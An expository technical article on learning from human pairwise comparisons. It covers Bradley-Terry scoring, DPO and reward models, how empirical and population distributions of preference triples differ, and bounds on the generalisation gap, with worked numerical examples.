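# Empirical and population distributions of preference triples, and the generalisation gap in learning from human comparisons

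## Preference data, reward models and the idea of risk

Learning from human comparisons is a way of training language models in which people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer process called post-training. In every form of the method, developers train on a finite list of comparisons, but they want a model that does well on comparisons nobody collected and, in the end, on prompts nobody has typed yet. Statisticians have long studied this kind of gap in ordinary classification. Preference learning adds a complication, because the training data are judgements about pairs of finished answers, while the trained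 model has to write its own answers.

### From a prompt to a triple

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer won. The comparison gives a preference triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing response.

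The triple doesn't record who made the choice, how strong the preference was, or whether another person would have agreed. Some annotators give ratings, say from 1 to 5, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the most common practice is to keep only the winner and the loser. Llama 2's developers included preference strength in the loss, then dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less and less as they scaled up.

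In most of the popular open datasets, a strong language model rather than a person picks the winner. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers used responses from a 32-billion-parameter model as the winners and responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family as the losers. The statistics below apply to all of these datasets, but the population a dataset represents depends on how its developers chose the winners.

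### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

Two people who see the same pair may disagree, so it makes sense to treat the outcome as random. Write $\eta(x, y, y')$ for the preference probability, the chance that response $y$ beats response $y'$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two scores matters:

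$$\eta(x,y,y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward margin. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves the margins unchanged, so a single score means little on its own. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can fail. For example, no set of scores fits a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

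To fit the scores, developers look for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For a triple whose winner has margin $m$ over its loser, the logistic loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

Using natural logarithms, the loss at a margin of 2 is $\log(1 + e^{-2}) \approx \log 1.135$. At a margin of 0, it is $\log 2$. At a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, it is $\log(1 + e^{2}) \approx \log 8.389$.

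| Margin of recorded winner over loser | Probability the model gives to the recorded outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |

Compared with a tie, a confident mistake raises the loss more than an equally confident correct ranking lowers it. A model with these three margins ranks one triple correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on the third, and its average loss is 0.982. A model that gives every response the same score would average 0.693.

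Even a perfect predictor has a positive loss when people disagree. Suppose 70% of judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. The lowest possible average loss is then 0.611, reached at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The loss remains positive because the other 30% of judges prefer $y'$ whatever the model predicts.

### Risk, and what training minimises

The population risk of a model is its average loss over all the comparisons that the collection process could have produced, weighted by their probability. The empirical risk is its average loss over the $n$ triples collected. A training program can compute only the empirical risk. The generalisation gap of a trained model is its population risk minus its empirical risk.

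*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every comparison comes from the same process and no draw influences another. Real datasets often fit this assumption poorly, for instance when one annotator labels hundreds of pairs.

Training also needs a model class, the set of predictors it can choose from. A small class, for example, might keep a language model frozen and score a response by a weighted sum of the few thousand numbers the model uses to represent the prompt and response (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' numbers. A much larger class allows every weight in the network to change. Empirical risk minimisation picks whichever predictor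 in the class has the lowest empirical risk.

That rule can lead to overfitting, where a model matches accidents of the sample that do not hold in the population. Suppose the list holds only one judgement of the earlier pair, on which 70% of judges agree, and that this judgement favours the majority's choice. If the model class can change this pair's margin without changing any other, a larger margin always lowers the empirical loss. At a margin of 5, the loss on the recorded judgement is 0.007, but the expected loss on a fresh judgement of the same pair is $0.7 \times 0.007 + 0.3 \times 5.007$, or 1.507, more than twice the loss at a margin of zero.

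Real training can resemble this example. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that preference datasets often hold only one or a few judgements per pair, while the models being trained can have billions of parameters. Lambert notes that a common precaution is to train reward models for only one pass through the data.

### Two routes from triples to a policy

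In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. This starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

On the two-stage route, developers begin by fitting a reward model. They take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and minimise the average logistic loss over the triples. With the fitted reward $\hat r$ in hand, they look for the policy that maximises

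$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. The standard algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update. The KL penalty is used largely because the reward model is accurate only on responses somewhat similar to those it was fitted to.

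Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. Take any reward $r$ and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

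$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and its minimum, zero, is at $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$.

The rearranged formula also works in the other direction. Any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the optimum for some reward, namely its own scaled log-ratio to the reference plus a term in $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out of the margin:

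$$m_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is the logistic loss at this margin, averaged over the list:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-m_\pi(x_i,\,y_{w,i},\,y_{l,i})}\big).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. The margin is then $0.1\times\log 4$, or 0.139, and the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.626. A margin of 2 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can produce this shift, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). For a 200-token winner, raising each token's probability by about 10% is enough.

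According to Lambert, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, though developers still use it widely because it is simple and quick to iterate on. This difference probably matters less for generalisation than what the two methods share. Both use human judgements only when minimising an average logistic loss over a fixed list of triples. The reinforcement learning stage generates many new responses, but in the basic method no human judges them.

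### Three quantities that go by the name of performance

A reward model can be evaluated by its logistic risk or by its preference accuracy, the share of comparisons on which it ranks the winner first, with half credit for ties. On a pair that splits judges 70 to 30, no model can expect an accuracy above 70%. Developers ultimately care about the true reward of the policy $\pi$'s own responses, $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[u(x,y)]$, where $u(x,y)$ is the real, unobserved quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

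A model's excess risk, which is its population risk minus the lowest that any predictor could reach, limits how far its population accuracy can fall below the best achievable. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result that this shortfall is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess risk. An excess risk of 0.02 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and reducing that limit to 2 points requires an excess risk of 0.0002. High accuracy does not guarantee low excess risk, however. The model that put a margin of 5 on the 70-to-30 pair has the best possible accuracy on that pair but a very high risk.

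The generalisation gap in risk can also be small when the gap in accuracy is large, and vice versa. If a model's margins are all 0.01 in size, with the right sign on every training triple but on only half of fresh ones, its risk rises by only 0.005 between the sample and the population, while its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If a model instead makes no mistakes on the training triples but gets 1% of fresh comparisons wrong by a margin of 100, its accuracy falls by one percentage point, while those mistakes alone add 1.0 to its population risk.

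Correct rankings are an even weaker guide to true reward. Under DPO, a pair is ranked correctly if the odds of the winner against the loser are higher than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.10, and the trained policy gives them 0.005 and 0.01. The pair counts as correct, even though the winner is half as likely as before and still less likely than the loser. The other 0.095 of probability has moved to responses outside this comparison, whose quality it does not measure.

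The two-stage route has a similar problem. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the reward is learned from comparisons but then used to train a policy, and that this mismatch can produce worse policies. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation moves probability towards the responses with the highest scores, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. These responses may have been rare in the preference data, or absent from it, so accuracy on held-out pairs is poor evidence of how well the model scores them.

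A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks does not guarantee that a policy trained with it will improve. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models (language models that write out a judgement), Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks of pairwise comparisons. It then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The measured reward climbed steadily in both runs. On periodic tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens.

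Errors in a reward model can also matter less than its accuracy suggests. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, wrong scores on responses the starting policy hardly ever produces have a negligible effect on training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise get stuck on it. When they reweighted accuracy to account for how harmful each error was, the new measures usually tracked language models' performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

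## How the two distributions are defined

Empirical risk and population risk average the same loss, the first over the empirical distribution $P_n$ and the second over the population distribution $P$. The list of triples determines $P_n$ exactly, whereas $P$ is a model of how the triples were generated and so depends on assumptions about prompts, responses and judges.

### The list as a distribution

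Write $z_i=(x_i,y_{w,i},y_{l,i})$ for the $i$-th triple, and $\delta_{z_i}$ for the point mass at $z_i$, the distribution that puts all its probability on that one triple. The empirical distribution is the average of these point masses:

$$P_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{z_i}.$$

Drawing from $P_n$ means picking a line of the list at random. A triple that appears three times in a list of five has probability 3/5, and a triple that does not appear has probability zero.

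The expectation of a function $f$ under a point mass is just the value of $f$ at that point, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_n}[f(z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(z_i).$$

With the logistic loss as $f$, the right-hand side is exactly the training loss, for both the reward model and DPO. The notation in the literature can obscure which distribution is meant. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses an expectation over $\mathcal D$ for the average over a finite dataset. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) uses an expectation over $\mathcal D_{tr}$ for the average over the distribution that the data came from.

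### Building the population distribution

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, split the process that generates a comparison into three draws. The first picks a prompt $x$ from a prompt distribution $\mu$. The second takes two responses, independently, from a model's distribution $\nu(\cdot\mid x)$. The third produces a label $a$, which is $1$ if the first response wins and $-1$ if the second does. Multiplying the probabilities gives

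$$P(x,y,y',a)=\mu(x)\,\nu(y\mid x)\,\nu(y'\mid x)\times\begin{cases}\eta(x,y,y') & \text{if } a=1,\\ 1-\eta(x,y,y') & \text{if } a=-1.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt comes up once in 1,000 draws, the model gives two short answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and 70% of judges prefer the first. The record "first answer, second answer, first wins" then has probability $0.001\times0.2\times0.1\times0.7$, or 14 in a million. The same record with the opposite label has probability 6 in a million.

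Kim and colleagues regard the prompts and responses as the reliable part of the data, because developers control them and uncertainty about them shrinks as more are added. They argue that more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in the labels, which come from inconsistent people or fallible automated judges. That seems right for systematic errors but wrong for random ones. If an automated judge favours long answers, $\eta$ itself differs from the preference the developers wanted, and more labels give a more precise estimate of $\eta$ without reducing that difference. If judges split 70 to 30 at random on a pair, enough labels will reveal the 70%.

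*Patterning in Practice* (2026) deals with an error of this second kind. It describes reward models that learn surface cues. These cues predict the winner in the distribution behind the training data, which is in practice whatever process produced the Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 dataset, so an unlimited sample from it would contain the same cues.

### Adding the judges

The factorisation treats $\eta$ as a given number, but part of its randomness comes from who does the judging. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define it as an average over people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the person an explicit first draw. The process picks a person $h$, then prompts for that person, then two responses to each prompt. The person prefers $y$ with probability $\eta_h(x,y,y')$, and the pooled preference probability is

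$$\eta(x,y,y')=\mathbb{E}_h\big[\eta_h(x,y,y')\big].$$

Barreto and colleagues call this equation an assumption and note that it suits the purpose only if the annotators represent the target users. When people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the average for a given prompt is over the people likely to write it, who may differ from the annotators as a whole.

A pooled probability of 0.7 for choosing $y$ could mean that 70% of people always choose $y$ and the rest never do, or that everyone chooses $y$ seven times in ten. Both populations give the same distribution over triples, since a triple does not record the judge. Real data probably mix the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and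 the two judgements independent, this would correspond to each person picking their usual side 80% of the time, because $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The sample is small, but it suggests that some variation would remain even with a single annotator.

Pooling can also change which response ranks first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to pooled judgements ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other alternatives. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the data compare all pairs equally often. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted score therefore ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B. This happens in the population itself, so collecting more comparisons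 would not change it.

### Two ways to write one comparison

Some authors write a comparison as an ordered triple $(x,y_w,y_l)$, with the winner before the loser. Others, including Wills and colleagues, write two responses in arbitrary order followed by a label, $(x,y,y',a)$. The labelled pair becomes the triple $(x,y,y')$ if $a=1$ and $(x,y',y)$ if $a=-1$. To convert a triple back, a fair coin toss decides the order of the two responses, and the label is $1$ if the winner comes first and $-1$ otherwise.

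The conversion brings in a factor of two. The triple in which $y$ beats $y'$ can come from $(x,y,y',1)$ or from $(x,y',y,-1)$, and both have the same probability. For two different responses, then,

$$P(x,y,y')=2\,\mu(x)\,\nu(y\mid x)\,\nu(y'\mid x)\,\eta(x,y,y').$$

In this ordered form, $P(x,y,y')$ is the probability that the process yields prompt $x$ with $y$ as the winner and $y'$ as the loser. Published formulas differ by a factor of two because the population DPO loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues print includes only the term in which the first response wins. This halves the expected loss but doesn't change its minimiser. Identical responses don't change the minimiser either, because Hu and colleagues assign them a preference probability of one half, which adds a constant to the loss.

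The ordered form does not record the order in which the judge saw the responses. This can matter when the model being trained is a judge that reads both responses at once. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained such judges and duplicated every pair with the positions swapped and the label flipped, a standard precaution against favouring one position. Written as triples, the duplicates are identical to the originals, so $P_n$ stays the same. A reward model that scores each response separately would gain nothing from the duplicates.

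### Recovering the preference probability from the triples

The construction above starts with $\eta$ and ends with $P$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, go the other way. They take any distribution over triples as given and use Bayes' rule to define the preference probability that it contains:

$$\eta_P(x,y,y')=\frac{P(x,y,y')}{P(x,y,y')+P(x,y',y)}.$$

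This is the share of wins for $y$ among all the occasions on which the process compares $y$ with $y'$. When $P$ has the factorised form above, everything except $\eta$ cancels and the formula returns the original $\eta$. The denominator, rescaled to add up to one, is their comparison distribution:

$$\widetilde P(x,\{y,y'\})\propto P(x,y,y')+P(x,y',y).$$

The marginal distribution over prompts and response pairs gives the probability of each prompt and pair, regardless of which response wins. If that probability is zero, the Bayes formula divides zero by zero and $\eta_P$ is undefined for that prompt and pair.

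Starting from the triples is useful because many datasets do not come from a judge looking at two independently sampled answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common recipe in which developers sample $N$ responses, label the best one the winner and pair it with a loser. Suppose there are four equally likely responses, A to D from best to worst, and a judge who never errs. If the loser is a fresh, independent sample from the model, B can appear as a winner over A, because the judge never compared the two directly. With $N=2$, the winner is A with probability 7/16 and B with probability 5/16, so A wins 58% of the recorded comparisons between them. With $N=4$, A wins 73%. If the loser instead comes from the remaining candidates, A always beats B, so the preference probability is exactly 1. These three cases define different populations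 of triples even though they share the same responses and judge.

A related case is the recipe for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, with winners from a large model and losers from a small one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever winner and loser are independent given the prompt, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ is the distribution of winners and $p_-$ that of losers. A response that is four times as likely from the large model as from the small one therefore has a score of $\log 4$. The score measures how typical the response is of the large model, which indicates quality only to the extent that the large model's typical answers are better.

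### What the logistic loss measures

Pukdee and colleagues use these two definitions to take the population loss apart. Assume for simplicity that the two responses in a comparison always differ. Let $q_r(x,y,y')=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ be the preference probability that a model with score $r$ predicts. For each pair, collect the term in which $y$ wins and the term in which $y'$ wins:

$$\mathcal L_P(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\widetilde P}\big[-\eta_P\log q_r-(1-\eta_P)\log(1-q_r)\big].$$

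The bracket is the cross-entropy between the true and the predicted probability. It equals the entropy of the true one,

$$H(\eta_P)=-\eta_P\log\eta_P-(1-\eta_P)\log(1-\eta_P),$$

plus a KL divergence between two coin flips,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta_P\,\|\,q_r)=\eta_P\log\frac{\eta_P}{q_r}+(1-\eta_P)\log\frac{1-\eta_P}{1-q_r}.$$

Hence

$$\mathcal L_P(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\widetilde P}\big[H(\eta_P)\big]}_{\text{does not depend on } r}+\;\mathbb{E}_{\widetilde P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\eta_P\,\|\,q_r)\big].$$

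The first term, the entropy, is the lowest risk any predictor could reach, so the second, the divergence, is the excess risk. For the pair on which judges split 70 to 30, the entropy is 0.611, and the divergence is 0.082 at a margin of 0 and 0.896 at a margin of 5.

If some score in the model class reproduces $\eta_P$, minimising the population loss recovers the preference probability of every pair that has positive weight in $\widetilde P$. If no score does, the result depends on which pairs appear in the data. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. When all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal scores, which leaves an excess risk of 0.082. When C and A are never compared, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C with probability 0.84, although the true probability is 0.3. Even unlimited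 data from that process would not correct this error, and the population risk does not include it.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the misspecified case by training small networks on simulated triples. When a Bradley-Terry model could represent the preferences, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 with 128 triples to 0.028 with 131,072. They then changed the preferences so that no scores could match them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. With these preferences, the average error fell only from 0.102 to 0.066. The learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both settings, so most of the remaining difference came from the model's form.

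### A list of five comparisons

The Bayes formula and the decomposition don't require $P$ to be a population, so both also apply to $P_n$. The empirical preference probability of a pair is the number of times the first response wins divided by the number of times the pair is compared. In the example list, judges compare A with B four times and C with D once, and never compare E with F. All the responses answer the same prompt. The last column shows one possible set of true values.

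| Pair | Recorded wins | Weight in the empirical comparison distribution | Empirical preference probability | Supposed true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| C against D | 1 to 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| E against F | none | 0 | undefined | 0.90 |

The empirical column depends only on the list. A 3 to 1 result has probability 0.35 if the true value is 0.60 and 0.29 if it is 0.90, so it is only weak evidence for one value over the other. With a single comparison, the empirical value must be 0 or 1, whatever the true value is.

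By the decomposition, the training loss is lowest when the predictor matches the empirical column. The lowest possible empirical risk is $0.8\times0.562$, or 0.450, because the pair with one label has zero entropy. With the supposed true probabilities and the same weights on the two compared pairs, no predictor could get below 0.676. The training loss can therefore fall well below the lowest loss achievable on new labels, and when a pair's empirical probability is exactly 1, its training loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

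More labels on each pair would improve the estimate of its true value, though slowly. Li and colleagues note that the average of $m$ independent labels is correct on average and has variance $\eta(1-\eta)/m$. For a true value of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.2 with four labels and 0.05 with 64. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that a pair with a true value of 0.8 can easily look unanimous in a small sample. Four labels on such a pair all agree 41% of the time.

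Few datasets have even four labels per comparison. Hu and colleagues point out that some public datasets hold one labelled pair per prompt, which makes every recorded preference probability 1. One of the source datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single labeller for most comparisons. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), no two people in PRISM rate the same item. The paper also examines MultiPref, which is unusual in having four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a single expert label would have hidden a lot of variation.

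However, a recorded 1 can also match the population value. This happens in best-of-$N$ data when the judge makes no errors and the loser is taken from the same candidates. The single result for C against D is consistent with both this explanation and a near-even split, and we can tell them apart only if we know how the data were collected.

### What converges as the list grows

The loss of a reward model trained on other data is an example of a function $f$ whose choice did not depend on the list. If the triples are independent draws from $P$ and $f$ has a finite mean, its average under $P_n$ converges to its average under $P$ by the law of large numbers. When the standard deviation of the loss is 0.6, the typical gap between the two averages is $0.6/\sqrt n$, or 0.006 for 10,000 triples. Held-out test sets work for this reason. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound for one fixed predictor,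 and need a further allowance for the size of the model class when training picks the predictor.

If $f$ is not fixed but depends on the list, its average under $P_n$ may not converge to its average under $P$. Let $f_n$ equal 1 on triples on the list and 0 on all others. Its average under $P_n$ is 1 for every $n$. Its average under $P$ is the probability that a fresh triple is already on the list, which for free-form text is close to zero. $P_n$ and $P$ can therefore differ almost completely in which triples can occur, even while the averages of fixed functions converge. A model that memorises its training data behaves somewhat like $f_n$.

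The space of texts is finite because Barreto and colleagues define prompts and responses as strings of tokens up to a maximum length, so $P_n$ eventually matches $P$ triple by triple. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{450}$ strings of length 100. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but there are still far too many sensible responses for a dataset to cover. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of about one half, a typical 100-token response has probability around $10^{-30}$, so two independent draws will practically never coincide. Long responses therefore receive repeated labels only when developers deliberately show the same pair to several people.

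Even if comparisons were drawn from only a million equally likely pairs, a list of 100,000 would leave about 90% of the pairs unseen.

A useful prediction for an unseen pair has to come from the model, whose shared parameters carry information from one comparison to another. Single labels can therefore be informative even though each gives an empirical probability of 0 or 1. Li and colleagues trained an automated judge on 50,000 labels in two ways, using either 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or 50,000 prompts with one label each. For the model Gemma-2-9B, the squared error of the judge's predicted preference probabilities on separate prompts was 0.097 with ten labels per prompt and 0.076 with one. This difference can't be attributed to the allocation of labels alone, because the ten-label judge learned by supervised fine-tuning and the one-label judge by reinforcement learning. The labels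 also came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so human disagreement might give a different result.

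## Bounding the gap for a trained model

The law of large numbers applies only to a model chosen without reference to the list, and only as $n$ goes to infinity. Developers have a finite list and choose the model because it fits that list. They therefore need a bound on the gap at a given $n$ that holds for whichever model training produces.

### One model fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality deals with averages of independent quantities that have a limited range. Suppose a model's loss always lies between 0 and $M$, and write $\mathcal L_{P_n}$ for its empirical risk. If the triples are independent draws from $P$ and played no part in choosing the model, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

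$$\big|\mathcal L_P(f)-\mathcal L_{P_n}(f)\big|\le M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Real datasets often break the independence assumption, but the assumption that the loss has a limited range is easy to satisfy. The logistic loss has no upper limit by itself. If we clip every score to lie between $-B$ and $B$, margins lie between $-2B$ and $2B$, and the loss is at most $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$. With $B=1$, $M$ is 2.127, and for 10,000 triples the two risks differ by at most 0.029 at 95% confidence.

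Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so the same calculation gives 0.014. A test on 10,000 held-out comparisons therefore measures a reward model's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points, however many parameters the model has.

The inequality does not apply to a model chosen on the same data used to measure its accuracy. Suppose judges are evenly split on every pair, so that every model has a population accuracy of 50%, and take 1,000 models that rank pairs arbitrarily and independently of each other. On 100 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality puts any one model's accuracy within 13.6 points of 50% with 95% confidence. The best of the thousand, however, will typically get about 66 right. The inequality still holds for each model, but choosing the best one selects a rare exception that it allows.

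One remedy is to require the inequality to hold for all $K$ models at once. Adding up their failure probabilities replaces $2/\alpha$ with $2K/\alpha$, which widens the range in the example from 13.6 to 23 points. The range depends on $K$ only through its logarithm, but for large networks it is still too wide to be useful. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. With 10,000 triples, the bound on its accuracy gap is about 1,970, although no accuracy gap can exceed 1.

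### A bound for the whole class

Counting settings is wasteful because many of them make nearly the same predictions. The standard approach instead measures how differently the models in a class can behave on $n$ samples. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest empirical risk in the class and $f^\circ$ the one with the lowest population risk. Then

$$\mathcal L_P(\hat f)-\mathcal L_P(f^\circ)=\underbrace{\mathcal L_P(\hat f)-\mathcal L_{P_n}(\hat f)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L_{P_n}(\hat f)-\mathcal L_{P_n}(f^\circ)}_{\text{at most }0}+\underbrace{\mathcal L_{P_n}(f^\circ)-\mathcal L_P(f^\circ)}_{\text{sampling error of }f^\circ}.$$

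The middle term cannot be positive, since $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of $f^\circ$, because $f^\circ$ doesn't depend on the sample. Only the generalisation gap needs a new argument. Adding $\mathcal L_P(f^\circ)-\mathcal L^*$ to both sides, where $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest risk of any predictor, turns the left-hand side into the excess risk.

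Since we don't know in advance which model training will pick, we bound the worst gap in the class,

$$U=\sup_{f}\big|\mathcal L_P(f)-\mathcal L_{P_n}(f)\big|.$$

The generalisation gap and the sampling error of $f^\circ$ are each at most $U$, so the trained model's risk is at most $2U$ above the best in the class. If the optimiser stops short of the minimum empirical risk, the bound increases by the difference between the model's empirical risk and that minimum.

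Wills and colleagues bound $U$ for preference data with a textbook argument. Imagine a second list of $n$ triples, drawn independently of the first and used only in the proof. A model's population risk is its expected average loss on this second list, so the gap becomes a difference between averages on two lists. Swapping the $i$-th triple of one list with the $i$-th of the other changes the sign of that term but not its distribution. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\epsilon_i$, equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. This leads to the Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal F$,

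$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. It is 0 for a class with a single function and 1 for a class whose values can match any pattern of signs on any sample. The expected one-sided gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses.

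Two further steps bound the complexity of the losses by that of the scores. The slope of the logistic loss lies between $-1$ and 0, so the loss never changes by more than the margin does. Such a function is called 1-Lipschitz, and applying it to a class can't increase the Rademacher complexity, by a standard inequality, so the losses are no more complex than the margins. Each margin is a difference between two scores, $s(x,y)-s(x,y')$, and the largest value of a difference is at most the sum of the largest values of its two terms. The complexity of the margins is therefore at most twice that of the class of scores $\mathcal S$.

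Finally, replacing one triple in the list moves the one-sided worst gap by at most $M/n$, so it rarely strays far from its expected value. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$U\le 4\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

A linear reward model shows how large the complexity term can be. Let the score be $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the frozen representation of prompt and response. Suppose $w$ and $\phi$ have length at most 1. The best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i\epsilon_i\phi_i$, and the expected length of that sum is at most $\sqrt n$, so $\mathfrak R_n\le1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 triples the bound is 0.01, whether $\phi$ has ten entries or 4,096, because this type of bound can depend on the size of the weights without depending on their number.

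The doubling step makes the bound looser than necessary. When the two responses are independent draws for the same prompt, the complexity of the linear margins is at most $\sqrt2/\sqrt n$, but doubling gives $2/\sqrt n$. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this step by using the complexity of the margins directly. Their theorem covers reweighted triples, and when all weights equal 1 it has the same confidence term as the bound of Wills and colleagues. In the linear example, omitting the doubling step reduces the complexity term in the excess risk from 0.080 to 0.057.

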